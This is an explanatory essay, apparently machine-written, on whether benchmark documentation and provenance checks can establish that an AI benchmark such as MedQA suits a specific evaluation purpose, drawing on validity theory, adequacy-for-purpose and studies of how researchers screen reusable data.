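# Can dataset documentation and provenance checks show that a benchmark suits its evaluation purpose?

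## What benchmarks, dataset documentation and fitness for purpose are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, researchers and buyers use benchmarks to measure and compare AI models. Each item is a question or task with a reference answer (or, for a programming task, an automatic test) that decides whether a response counts as correct. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a much-cited definition by Raji and colleagues, which includes data, a metric, and people's interpretation of the two as representing some task or set of abilities.

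One example is MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from professional medical examinations. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) prints one of its items in full. A 27-year-old man comes to urgent care with three days of pain on urination, and he recently had unprotected sex on a trip abroad. The item also gives his temperature, blood pressure and pulse, the findings of a physical examination, and laboratory results that show white blood cells in the urine but a negative culture. The model must choose the most likely cause from *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. The reference answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. A model's score is the percentage of items for which it picks the reference answer. The best system that Jin and colleagues tried scored 36.7% on the English test questions, or roughly 467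 out of 1,273, while blind guessing among four options would yield about 25%.

Those 1,273 questions are a tenth of the English part of MedQA. Jin and colleagues randomly divided its 12,723 questions into three named parts, called splits, with 10,178 questions for training, 1,272 for development and the rest for testing. A model learns from the training split. Developers use the development split to tune their choices, and they are supposed to leave the test split alone until the end. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarizes the arrangement as "Anything goes on the training set", with the test set used to rank the models. This arrangement is easiest to enforce when a model learns mostly from the benchmark's own training split. Today's large language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and outsiders usually cannot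 inspect those collections.

People evaluate models for different reasons. Branford and Kraft repeat a list of four: to guide development, to select a model for a use, to judge whether a system is ready to deploy, and to learn what models can do in general. Suppose someone at a British hospital proposes using MedQA scores to choose a model that will draft replies to patients' written questions. The hospital would be selecting a product, whereas Jin and colleagues wrote for researchers and hoped that MedQA would spur better methods for answering questions from large bodies of text.

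### Reusing data that other people made

Nobody at the hospital wrote MedQA's questions, so the hospital is using secondary data. *Discovering Data Needed for Research*, a survey article on how researchers find and reuse data, uses that term for data that its users did not create. Data discovery is the work of finding candidate datasets and judging whether they meet a need. *Toward Resource Rational Dataset Search Interfaces* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether a dataset fits a task often becomes clear only when someone tries to use it, so any earlier judgment is provisional. Publishing more data does not solve the problem. *Bridging the Data Discovery Gap* (Wu, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent gap between the data that repositories hold and the data that researchers manage to find, and attributes much of it to thin metadata (the descriptive information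 attached to a dataset).

Opening a data file is sometimes enough to understand it, but the file rarely contains everything a reader needs to interpret it. A meteorologist who sees the number 35 in a weather station's log book knows from experience with such logs that it means millimetres of water in a rain gauge, which a reader without that background could not tell. In *Talking datasets*, Koesten, Gregory and colleagues (2019) study how researchers approach sensemaking, the activities by which a person comes to understand an unfamiliar dataset. They report general agreement in the earlier literature that it is almost impossible to reuse data well without any context. They also relay the point that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit and never reaches the documentation.

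Some of the missing context is provenance, the record of where data came from, who made it and what was done to it. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, includes in its definition that people can use provenance to assess a thing's quality, reliability or trustworthiness (*PROV-Overview*, 2013). MedQA's provenance includes facts that no reader could recover from the items alone. Its questions come from real examinations and mock tests, all freely available online. Jin and colleagues removed duplicates, shuffled the answer options and, for the American questions, deleted one wrong option at random, partly to stay within copyright law. A doctor reading the four options in the urgent-care item would have no reason to suspect that there had been a fifth.

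For a long time machine learning had no standard way to record such information. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet is a long list of questions for the people who make a dataset, beginning with why they made it. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset makers to think harder while building, and users to have the information they need to make an informed choice. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, developed a shorter form at Google. A data card is a structured summary of a dataset's origin, contents, intended uses and limits, including things that nobody could infer from the data, such as intended use. A benchmark card does the same for a benchmark, and also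 explains what the benchmark measures and how its scoring works.

### Fitness as a relation between data and a use

A dataset is fit for purpose if it is good enough for one stated use. Researchers on data quality have long held that a dataset's quality depends on its use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the idea to a 1996 study in which Wang and Strong asked data consumers, rather than database designers, what quality meant to them. Their answers included accuracy, relevance, timeliness and an appropriate amount of data. The last three can be judged only once someone has said what the data are for.

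Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, imagine a meteorologist who adds up a year of weekly rain-gauge readings. Wind blows some rain past the gauge, but her total is within 8% of the true rainfall. The same readings are adequate if she needs an estimate within 10%, but not if she needs one within 5%. She might still reach 5% if she also had good wind records and an equation for the loss, because she could then correct the total. A colleague who already knew the true rainfall could use the same equation and readings to estimate the wind.

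The philosopher Wendy Parker first developed this way of thinking for scientific models such as climate simulations. (Her "models" are tools for studying the world. In the hospital's case, the tool being judged is the benchmark, and the AI model is what it measures.) Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, gives two definitions of adequacy. On the narrower one, a tool is adequate for a purpose in a particular instance if using it achieves the purpose, even by luck. On the more demanding one, a tool is adequate for a purpose in a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a simulation of storm surge, the rise of the sea along a coast near a hurricane. The simulation is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it with their usual procedure in their usual conditions, will very probably predict correctly whether the water will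 pass a hazardous level in the next 48 hours.

That example includes five things that, on Parker's account, the tool must suit jointly: the part of the world in question, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. There can be a problem with any of them. For instance, extremely accurate equations may be useless for explanation if their users can't see what matters in them.

By this standard, two uses of MedQA differ fairly sharply. A research group wants to know whether its new method for retrieving evidence from medical textbooks beats an older one, so it runs both on the same 1,273 questions. The questions require textbook knowledge, the reference answers are settled, and the group only needs to know the difference between the methods. The hospital's target is the quality of replies to people who write in. A patient with the same infection as the man in the sample item might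 write only that it has burned since Tuesday and ask whether to come in. That message contains no urine test result and no four answer options. A good reply may have to ask the patient a question, and a worried person must be able to understand it. The English questions in MedQA also come from American examinations, while the hospital follows British practice. The hospital's method matters too, including whether it simply buys the top scorer, and so do the circumstances, above all whether a clinician reads each draft before it goes out.

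MedQA could still be useful to the hospital. A tool is either adequate or not, but Parker treats fitness as a matter of degree, by ranking versions of a goal from barely acceptable to ideal and asking which is the highest a tool can achieve. For the hospital, weeding out models that lack basic medical knowledge would rank low, and picking the candidate that writes the safest replies would rank high. MedQA might well be good enough for the first but not the second.

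Parker separates several kinds of evidence about whether a tool suits its purpose. One is how the tool was built. A climate model with no internal ocean dynamics can't show how those dynamics will change, so this one fact is enough to rule it out for that purpose. Favourable facts about construction are weaker evidence. Learning that a mouse shares certain biochemical pathways with humans raises confidence that it will be useful for testing a drug, but doesn't establish that it will. The other main source of evidence is performance. A direct test looks at a sample of real uses. For the hospital, that would mean checking whether models with higher MedQA scores write better replies to its patients. Where a direct test is dangerous or impossible, an evaluator can look at performance in a similar setting and allow for the differences, though these are often hard to judge. Documentation and provenance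 mostly supply evidence about construction, so if Parker's examples are typical, they should be better at showing that a benchmark is unsuitable than at showing that it is suitable.

Parker considers the objection that this view asks too much, since evaluators often can't tell whether a tool is adequate for what they want. She suggests they look for an easier purpose that is still of interest, and accept that sometimes there won't be one. Another objection is that the view blames tools for failures that have other causes. She replies that the verdict covers only the use in question, so a benchmark that fails the hospital may be excellent for the research group. A more recent objection is closest to the hospital's situation. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) draws on microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good tool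 for evaluation when different people generate and use the data. That is the case here, since Jin and colleagues could not have had this hospital in mind, and the hospital knows only what they wrote down. This seems more a reason to doubt how often users can reach a verdict than to think that quality is independent of use.

### Complete, true, suitable

People who ask whether a benchmark has good documentation tend to treat three questions as one: whether the documentation is complete, whether it is accurate, and whether the benchmark suits its evaluation purpose.

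Completeness is the easiest to check, because it takes only the document and a list of what it should contain. But a card for MedQA could have every field filled in and still be wrong if it said that all the questions come from official examinations, since some come from mock tests. Finding that error would mean going back to the sources. Even if the card were both complete and accurate, the hospital would not know whether models that score high on MedQA also give patients good replies. Conversely, a benchmark with a half-empty card may suit a use very well.

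Gebru and colleagues thought a datasheet might reveal that a dataset does not measure what its makers say it measures, but they did not intend it to prove that the dataset does, or to prove what the dataset contains. Pushkarna and colleagues likewise saw a need for ways to assess documentation separately from the dataset it describes.

An evaluator should put in more effort when more depends on the answer. Screening means using easily available information, such as a title, a short description, the publisher's name or a few sample rows, to decide which benchmarks to examine more closely. Verification means gathering evidence strong enough to accept or reject a stated claim of fitness. Problems arise when someone reports screening as verification. For example, reading the abstract of the MedQA paper is screening and takes a few minutes, while having clinicians compare model scores with the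 quality of actual draft replies would be verification and could take weeks.

### How benchmarks differ from other data

A benchmark differs from other datasets in two ways, and both make the reuser's checks harder to rely on.

The value of a benchmark depends on what was in the tested model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by using the answer key. The score alone cannot distinguish them. Contamination, the presence of test items or material derived from them in a model's training data, need not involve cheating. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes, including automated collection of the benchmark's own files, exposure through blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, and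 deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Angulo and colleagues add that prior exposure matters only when it lets the model reach the answer without using the ability being tested. A medical student who has read the textbook is not cheating, but one who has memorised the letter of each correct option has shown very little knowledge. The same benchmark can therefore be sound for one model and worthless for another, and a dataset card written at release cannot cover the training data of models that do not exist yet.

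A benchmark score stands for something that nobody can observe directly. MedQA's score, for example, supposedly reflects medical knowledge or clinical reasoning. Such a thing is called a construct, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines as a theoretical, unobservable attribute that a test is intended to measure. People may use the same word for a construct and still disagree about it. Branford and Kraft give the example of mathematical ability, which a software engineer may want to measure to know how accurate an application will be, and a cognitive scientist to compare machines with people. Validity, a notion from psychological testing, concerns whether the evidence supports reading a score in a given way. A perfect record of where the items came from would not settle this, because it describes only the items, and any such reading is a claim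 about the model.

People judge other people's data by its documentation, its provenance and their own inspection. To find out whether these can establish that a benchmark measures what an evaluator needs it to measure, the hospital has to work through the checks. It first writes down its purpose precisely enough that evidence could show that a benchmark doesn't suit it, and then screens the available benchmarks. For those that remain, it reads the documentation, traces the test items to their sources and looks for signs that the candidate models have trained on them. It then examines the items and the scoring, and compares the scores with evidence from outside the benchmark. Only then does it decide whether to use MedQA, and for what.

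## Writing the evaluation purpose as a claim that can be checked

If the hospital writes down its purpose as "we need a medical benchmark", any set of medical questions qualifies, including MedQA. The hospital needs a statement that evidence could contradict. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also starts with the purpose. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that it opened for comment until March 2026, NIST asks evaluators to define clear objectives and then select benchmarks that meet them.

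### Validity is about what people read into a score

People who design examinations and psychological tests have worked on this problem for decades. Their main guidance in the United States is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publish it jointly with a body for testing specialists, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The 2014 edition treats validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a proposed use, so a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. Each interpretation of the same scores needs its own support, and anyone who uses a test for a purpose that nobody has validated must justify that use. By this rule, the hospital must justify using MedQA to choose a product, since Jin and colleagues never proposed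 it for that purpose.

Michael Kane, a prominent theorist of test validity, turned the idea into a procedure in which evaluators write out the steps that lead from the answers to the decision, then check whether each step is plausible. The hospital would reason roughly as follows. A model picks the right letter, so it deserves credit for a correct answer. Its percentage on 1,273 questions indicates how it would do on other questions of the same kind. A model that does well on such questions will also reply well to patients, so the hospital should license it. If the answer key is sound and the model hasn't seen the questions before, the steps leading to the claim about other exam questions are fairly safe. Most of the doubt lies in the step from exam questions to patients.

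Older textbooks divided validity into content, criterion and construct validity, and treated the three as interchangeable. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called that view fragmented and incomplete, partly because it ignored the social consequences of using the scores. He argued for a single judgment about what scores mean and how people use them. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns: support for what a score means and support for how people use it. In the hospital's case, strong evidence that MedQA measures medical knowledge would not show that the hospital should buy the top-scoring model. But the hospital needs both kinds of support, so for its purposes the dispute is mostly about terminology.

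### The hospital's claim

*A validity-driven approach to the understanding of the personal and societal burden*, a project on measuring low back pain, reprints three of the testing standards that deal with stating a claim. Under these standards, a test's developer should say, among other things, how to interpret and use the scores, which populations the test suits, and what construct it assesses.

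MedQA came with little of this. Jin and colleagues describe the source examinations as tests of a physician's ability to apply knowledge and principles, but they wanted a machine to find evidence in textbooks and reason over it. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues treat MedQA as a test of diagnostic reasoning in one place and of medical knowledge in another. They also point out that the benchmark specifies no disease, population or demographic focus. They want every medical benchmark to come with explicit claims that hospitals can test. Until that happens, the hospital has to write the claim itself. Because it is choosing a product, it should also state the conditions of use, the decision, and how large an error would change that decision.

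| Part of the claim | Too vague to check | What the hospital could write |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Medical ability | Drafting replies that are clinically safe, ask for missing information and make sense to the patient |
| People and settings | Patients | Adult outpatients who write to the hospital in English and receive care under British guidance |
| Conditions of use | With human oversight | The model sees the message and a short summary of the record; a clinician checks every draft before it goes out |
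| Decision | Choosing an AI model | Which of three models to license for a year |
| Size of error | It must be accurate | Choosing a model that needs over three more safety corrections per hundred drafts than the best one |

The claim about MedQA then reads: under these conditions, the model with the highest MedQA score will need at most three more safety corrections per hundred drafts than the best of the three. The numbers are invented, but a real hospital would have to choose some. It now knows what would prove the claim wrong. If the top scorer needs nine corrections per hundred drafts and a rival needs four, MedQA has led the hospital to the wrong model. (A trial of only a hundred drafts each would be too small to tell these rates apart reliably.)

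The construct is harder to write than it looks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) relays a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", and distinguishes having an ability from showing it. A model might be able to ask a patient how long the pain has lasted, yet answer straight away because its instructions don't suggest asking. The hospital cares about what the model does in the hospital's own setup. Safety corrections also capture only part of what makes a good reply. A draft can be safe and still leave the patient confused, so the claim in its present form covers only one element of the construct.

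Conditions of use affect which errors matter. A clinician checking a draft reply will probably notice an absurd dose, but may not notice a missing warning if the draft looks sensible. Conditions of use also affect which form of test is suitable. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for people who run existing evaluations, distinguishes multiple-choice tests from open-ended ones, where many responses can be correct. Replying to patients is an open-ended task, whereas MedQA is a multiple-choice test.

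Part of the tolerable error is statistical. If a model answers 90% of MedQA's 1,273 test questions correctly, and those questions are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points either way. For two models that both score near 90%, the margin on the difference is about 2.3 points if their errors are independent. It is usually smaller because models tend to miss the same questions. NIST has also tested more elaborate statistical methods on the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, and reports that in many cases these methods quantify the uncertainty more precisely.

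None of this shows how MedQA scores relate to the number of safety corrections. A two-point lead might correspond to five fewer corrections per hundred drafts, or to no reduction. Testing on more exam questions would reduce the margin of error on the exam score, but it wouldn't help estimate that relationship.

### Five sources of evidence

AERA, APA and NCME sort the evidence for a claim into five sources: the content of the test, the processes by which test-takers respond, the test's internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. A dataset card or paper is enough for some of this evidence, because it records what the makers did. Other evidence requires a study, and the document can only report the result. Some evidence does not exist until the hospital uses the scores.

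Documents can help most with evidence about content. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the subject, counts procedures for sampling, developing and scoring the items as content evidence, such as a test blueprint or a panel of experts. A document can record all of this, but it describes what the makers covered, and the hospital needs to know whether that matches what its patients ask. Jin and colleagues had two doctors check whether their collection of textbooks contained enough to answer a sample of 100 questions for each exam, and it did for 88% of the American ones. This check tested how well the textbooks cover the questions, so it doesn't show that the questions cover medicine. Alaa and colleagues came closer to what the hospital needs by comparing MedQA with clinical notes from a large academic medical centre. MedQA emphasised diagnosis over treatment, and its cases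 contained far fewer medical concepts than the notes did.

Response processes are the ways in which test-takers reach their answers. Researchers can study them in people by asking them to think aloud. For a model, they can read its written reasoning, although that may not reflect how it reached the answer, or change the question and check whether the model still answers correctly. Alaa and colleagues varied the number of options in MedQA and found that every model did worse with more of them. Some of the drop occurs because guessing succeeds less often with more options, but the result does suggest that the options themselves help models answer. Documentation can report such results only for the models its authors tested, so it can't show whether a model released the following year has memorised the answers.

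Internal structure concerns how the items relate to one another. If MedQA measures one ability, models that get the harder questions right should mostly get the easier ones right too. Researchers check this by analysing many models' results on each item, so a document can report it only after those models have been tested. A pattern found among the systems of 2020, which got barely a third of the English questions right, also may not hold among models that get nearly all of them right.

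Relations to other variables include whether scores agree with other tests of the same construct and whether they predict something that matters outside the test. This source of evidence bears most directly on the hospital's claim. A document can report studies from elsewhere, such as the one in which Alaa and colleagues found only a modest correlation between MedQA scores and accuracy on real cases. But only the hospital can find out how well scores predict the number of corrections to its own drafts.

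The last source, consequences, is the one that a document written at release cannot supply. Suppose the hospital announces that it has bought the model with the best score on doctors' exams, and its clinicians start to skim the drafts. More errors then reach patients, though neither the model nor MedQA has changed. Cizek would treat this as a reason against using the score, but not as evidence about what the score means. Whether or not he is right, the hospital has to watch for this effect after the purchase.

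### What benchmark papers state

The hospital would have less to do if benchmark makers routinely defined what they measure and defended the definition. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often they do. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, starting in 2018 for three of them and 2020 for the others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189 articles, and screening with the language model GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

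About 78% of the articles defined the construct. The review reports that 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that people use the term in several ways or that it has no clear definition. The appendix lists 225 contested constructs and 203 widely agreed ones, which would put the share slightly above half. Either way, a construct name taken from a benchmark's title has about an even chance of being one that experts disagree about.

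Benchmark developers often chose items for convenience. They took all the items from easily available data in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and some of the items in another 27.0%. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark made from it won't test how well a model calculates with harder ones. MedQA has a similar problem, since examiners write questions that contain everything needed to answer them.

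Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half, 53.4%, offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it should. Some 31.2% supposedly compared their results with a more realistic setting, but the appendix shows that most of these are benchmarks that the reviewers judged realistic in themselves. Just 23 articles made an actual comparison. (The reviewers' instructions give MedQA versus supporting doctors in practice as an example of what they were looking for.)

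These figures describe what authors wrote and don't measure how good their benchmarks are. The reviewers' judgments were also not fully reliable. When two people coded the same article, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. And because the figures cover only conference papers, they leave out benchmarks that companies publish on their own or that appear in medical journals. Even so, the hospital can't count on finding a usable claim in a benchmark's paper.

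### Assumptions about deployment

Even a clearly defined construct does not describe the circumstances in which people will use the model. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, argue that these circumstances explain why models do so much worse with patients than on tests. They attribute the gap to unwritten assumptions and say better questions would close only part of it.

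The assumptions fall into two groups that need different data to test. Task assumptions concern the conversation, for example that patients write the way doctors do, or that one message contains all the facts. An evaluator can test them by comparing benchmark questions and answers with a sample from real use. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, for example that the patient follows the advice, or that a clinician's approval means a better diagnosis. An evaluator cannot test these with conversations alone.

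The main example is a randomised trial led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks. When models received a complete description of a case written by doctors, they named the right condition 95% of the time. When members of the public talked to the models about the same kind of case, the figure fell to 34%, no better than for people without a model. Raman and colleagues write the gap between deployment performance *R_D* and benchmark performance *R_B* as a sum of contributions, one for each assumption *a*:

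*R_D* − *R_B* = Σ Γ_*a*

They then relax the assumptions one at a time. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with patients' messages lowers accuracy from 95% to 83%, and moving from a single message to a conversation lowers it to 64%. They attribute this drop of 31 percentage points to task assumptions. They attribute the remaining 30 points, from 64% to 34%, to outcome assumptions, chiefly that the person, not the model, makes the final decision.

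This split is less precise than it looks. The 30 points are a remainder, so they include anything else that differed between the conversations and the trial. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that each assumption's share also depends on the order in which one relaxes them, and all the figures come from one study. The more solid finding seems to be that a large part of the loss remained after the test conversations had become much more realistic. A hospital that replaced MedQA with realistic patient messages would have a better benchmark, but it still wouldn't know what its clinicians and patients do with the drafts.

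To address this, they propose a form called a BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's designers fill in one side once, with facts such as who wrote the questions, whether each question contains all the necessary information, and what outcome the score measures. Each prospective user fills in the other side, marking whether each assumption holds in their own setting.

Raman and colleagues completed a card for medical licensing exams, and the hospital could reuse most of the designers' side for MedQA. MedQA is a poor match for the hospital's use on every line of the card. Its questions are complete, but patients leave things out. Each question is a single exchange, although a patient may write back. The model's answer is final on the exam, while at the hospital a clinician decides what to send. The exam is scored by the number of correct answers, and the hospital wants patients to get safe advice they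 can use. These differences alone don't refute the hospital's claim, which concerns only how three models rank. If incomplete messages made all three models' drafts worse by the same amount, the model with the highest exam score could still write the best drafts. The card lists the differences that might change the ranking, and the hospital would have to test those.

Raman and colleagues suggest testing in stages. The hospital would first collect a sample of real messages and measure how far performance falls on them. If the drop is small or the hospital can fix it, the next step would be to test the outcome assumptions that matter most, using behavioural studies or a randomised trial where published evidence is lacking.

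Cost is an obvious objection, and they reply that testing task assumptions takes only a few samples. That is plausible for messages already in the hospital's archive, but testing outcome assumptions may take a randomised trial, which could easily cost more than the licence. Practitioners already know that patients don't write like examiners, which may make testing seem unnecessary, but few could have predicted that in this trial switching to a conversation would lower accuracy more (19 points) than switching to patients' own wording (12 points). As Raman and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards lead to better choices.

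### General-purpose benchmarks

Many benchmark makers would say that this asks too much of them because they build general tests, and a maker of rulers needn't know what people will measure. This position is common in practice. Bean and colleagues coded 321 benchmarks as measuring a general capability and only 118 as measuring a specific application.

Nobody can list every use in advance, as the objection says. The BenchmarkCard allows for this, since its designers describe only their own choices and leave users to judge whether the benchmark suits a particular use. But a general test still needs a stated construct. A ruler doesn't need a list of uses because everyone agrees on what length is, but people don't agree on what reasoning or medical knowledge is. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what it means to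 be capable at the task, and they show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions. Readers have a harder time disputing that theory when the paper leaves it out.

A test also reflects its makers' choices, whether or not they call it general. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks and concluded in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that no benchmark is neutral. MedQA's makers chose American exams for the English part, a single right answer for each question, and cases with complete information. These choices suit the research group better than the hospital.

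Even a good benchmark's scores have limited generality. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of math problems, to be generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but they ask for more clarity when people use its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. How far the scores need to generalize depends on the user's purpose, so the user has to state that purpose even if the benchmark's maker can't.

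### What a ranking can support without a construct

If the hospital gives up on defining the construct and looks only at the order of the models, the ranking still shows which model answered more of these questions correctly, with these instructions and on this date. If the gap is larger than the margin of error, the hospital can also predict that the same model would do better on further questions from the same source. These conclusions are enough for the research group with its two retrieval methods.

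A model that ranks first on one capability benchmark will probably do well on others, even those meant to measure a different concept. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and measured how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. Among capability benchmarks, the rankings often agreed as strongly between benchmarks meant to measure different concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, as between those meant to measure the same one.

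That is useful for a rough first selection, but it weakens the case for MedQA in particular. If a benchmark of another ability would rank the three models in much the same order, the hospital has learned which model is generally strongest, and the medical content of the questions has added little. The finding may also be less helpful for comparing models of similar ability. The open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and almost any test will rank a very large model above a tiny one. The hospital's three candidates are probably all large and recent, so their order could depend much more on which test the hospital picks.

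Desai and colleagues found a different result for safety benchmarks: even when benchmarks tested the same safety concept, their model rankings often agreed only weakly. One well-known test of social bias, scored by accuracy, produced a ranking closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks. A hospital mainly worried about unsafe replies therefore has little reason to trust a benchmark's ranking just because its title includes the word "safety".

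A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the models is good enough to use. Even if MedQA ranked the three models correctly for drafting replies, the best one might still write too many unsafe drafts for the hospital to use it. To rule that out, the hospital would need to know how many errors each model makes on messages like the hospital's own, and how many of those errors its clinicians catch.

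## How data users screen candidate datasets, and what carries over to benchmarks

The hospital now has a claim to test, but it can't examine every medical benchmark closely, so it has to choose which ones to examine further. Most research on this kind of choice is about people who reuse ordinary data, such as tables of disease counts or crime figures.

### Making sense of an unfamiliar spreadsheet

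Koesten and colleagues asked 31 researchers from many fields to describe two datasets aloud for someone who couldn't see the data and was deciding whether to use it. One was a dataset the researchers had brought, usually their own. The other was a spreadsheet of swine flu cases and deaths by country, with missing values, inconsistent formatting and some ambiguous columns. From the interviews and 26 screen recordings, Koesten and colleagues identified three clusters of activity, which they call inspecting, engaging with content and placing in context.

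Inspecting means getting an overview. Most participants scrolled across and down the spreadsheet, clicked on the column headers and named the topic early on.

Engaging with content means working out how the values relate to each other and whether they make sense. Errors and oddities helped participants do this. One noticed a very high rate for the Falkland Islands and realised that it came from a single case in a tiny population. Another saw that Armenia had three deaths but a blank in the column for whether a country had any. Koesten and colleagues conclude that such "strange things" help people engage with the data, and they suggest that software should flag them rather than remove them.

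Placing data in context means relating it to the world, to a field's conventions and to how it was collected. Participants struggled to do this, partly because nobody had told them why the data existed. One asked whether the death figures were an exact count from hospitals or an estimate from a sample, which the spreadsheet did not show.

The hospital could inspect MedQA in a few minutes, and one of its doctors could engage with the content in an afternoon. But the hospital's claim depends mostly on placing, because the hospital needs to know how exam questions relate to patients' messages. Expertise may not reduce the need for background information. Many participants thought colleagues in their own field would want more detail than outsiders would about how the data came about.

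All the participants in the study were researchers, they saw only one unfamiliar spreadsheet, and none of them went on to use it. Koesten and colleagues describe how the participants made sense of the data but did not test whether they understood it correctly.

### What researchers say they look for

For *Lost or Found?*, Gregory, Groth and colleagues (2020) emailed a survey to 150,000 published authors and posted it to a few discussion lists, receiving 1,677 complete responses from 105 countries. Asked what matters when they evaluate data for reuse, 89% of respondents rated information about collection conditions and methods as important or extremely important. The figures were 73% for ease of access, 71% for the reputation of the source (such as a repository or journal), and 62% for the reputation of the person who created the data.

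Nearly three quarters of respondents said they explore data themselves, for example with statistical checks or graphs. Half said that conversations within their personal networks help them make sense of data. Some also distrusted data that seemed perfect, and one pointed out that a dataset without any errors might be fabricated.

The survey listed "benchmarking" as one possible use of data, and Gregory and colleagues looked for links between each use and the information people wanted. Benchmarking and calibration had the fewest links. That might mean that people who benchmark have no distinctive needs, or that they ask for too little information. It might also mean nothing, since the statistical test was cautious and can miss real links, and the survey was not specifically about AI benchmarks.

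The survey's response rate was 1.1%, and 80% of respondents had shared their own data, so they were probably more interested in documentation than most researchers are. Their habits were also self-reported, and someone who rates collection methods as extremely important may still not read about them when busy.

### Cheap checks before costly ones

Liu and colleagues studied why people check some things about a dataset and skip others. They surveyed 41 people with at least two years' experience of data work, including analysts, scientists, engineers and journalists, and asked each to describe one successful and one failed search for data. In interviews, ten of them also talked through how they would choose among several imaginary datasets.

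To sort the answers, Liu and colleagues adapted a list of criteria that Koesten had drawn from interviews with 20 data professionals. The list also appears in Koesten's doctoral thesis, *A User Centred Perspective on Structured Data Discovery* (2019). Liu and colleagues added five criteria: required attributes, documented use, community adoption, cost, and whether the user can contact the provider.

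| Group | What people want to know about a dataset | A question it raises about MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Context, coverage, required attributes, original purpose, documented use, community adoption, level of detail, preview, period covered | Do the questions cover what outpatients write about? |
| Usability | Clear labels, documentation, licence, cost, access, compatibility with the user's tools, natural language, file format, structure, right to share, contact with the provider | Does the licence allow the hospital to use it? |
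| Quality | Collection methods, provenance, evidence of validation, completeness, what has been excluded | Who checked the reference answers? |

People paid attention to different criteria depending on their task, rather than working through a fixed checklist. Those who wanted to feed data into an automated process, such as training a model, cared most about structure, collection methods and statistical adequacy, since problems with these would carry through to the output. Those who wanted to draw a conclusion looked for the right variables, few gaps and a credible source. Those who wanted to inform the public, such as journalists, would accept flawed data if they could explain the flaws to readers.

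Using a benchmark combines features of these tasks. Running MedQA is an automated process, so the hospital's technical staff will naturally check that the files load and the answer format is consistent. But the hospital wants to decide which model to license, so it also needs the checks that analysts make. Because it has to pick one model, it can't handle flawed data as journalists do, by printing a warning beside the figure.

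People also began with details they could see quickly, such as titles, descriptions, sources, column names and sample rows, and did slower checks only if a dataset looked promising or a doubt began to matter. They eventually settled for a workable dataset. One participant chose free data with "good enough" precision over a more precise paid version, and another said they would use a problematic dataset with caveats if it were the only one available.

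Documentation served two functions. Early on, its existence reassured people. One participant said the documents were not very useful but gave the impression of a well-documented dataset. Later, people read specific parts to clear up a particular confusion. This is a sensible way to save time, but a long page of documentation can raise the hospital's opinion of a benchmark before anyone has read it. Documentation does show that someone put effort into the benchmark, but that effort may have gone into something the hospital doesn't need.

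When searching and reading didn't help, people asked someone. One journalist reported always learning more from talking to the data's publisher than from a sheet. Koesten and colleagues saw something similar in their own interviews, where important details often came up only when the interviewer and the data's owner looked at the data together. Asking requires knowing whom to ask and having time to wait for a reply.

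### When software finds the data

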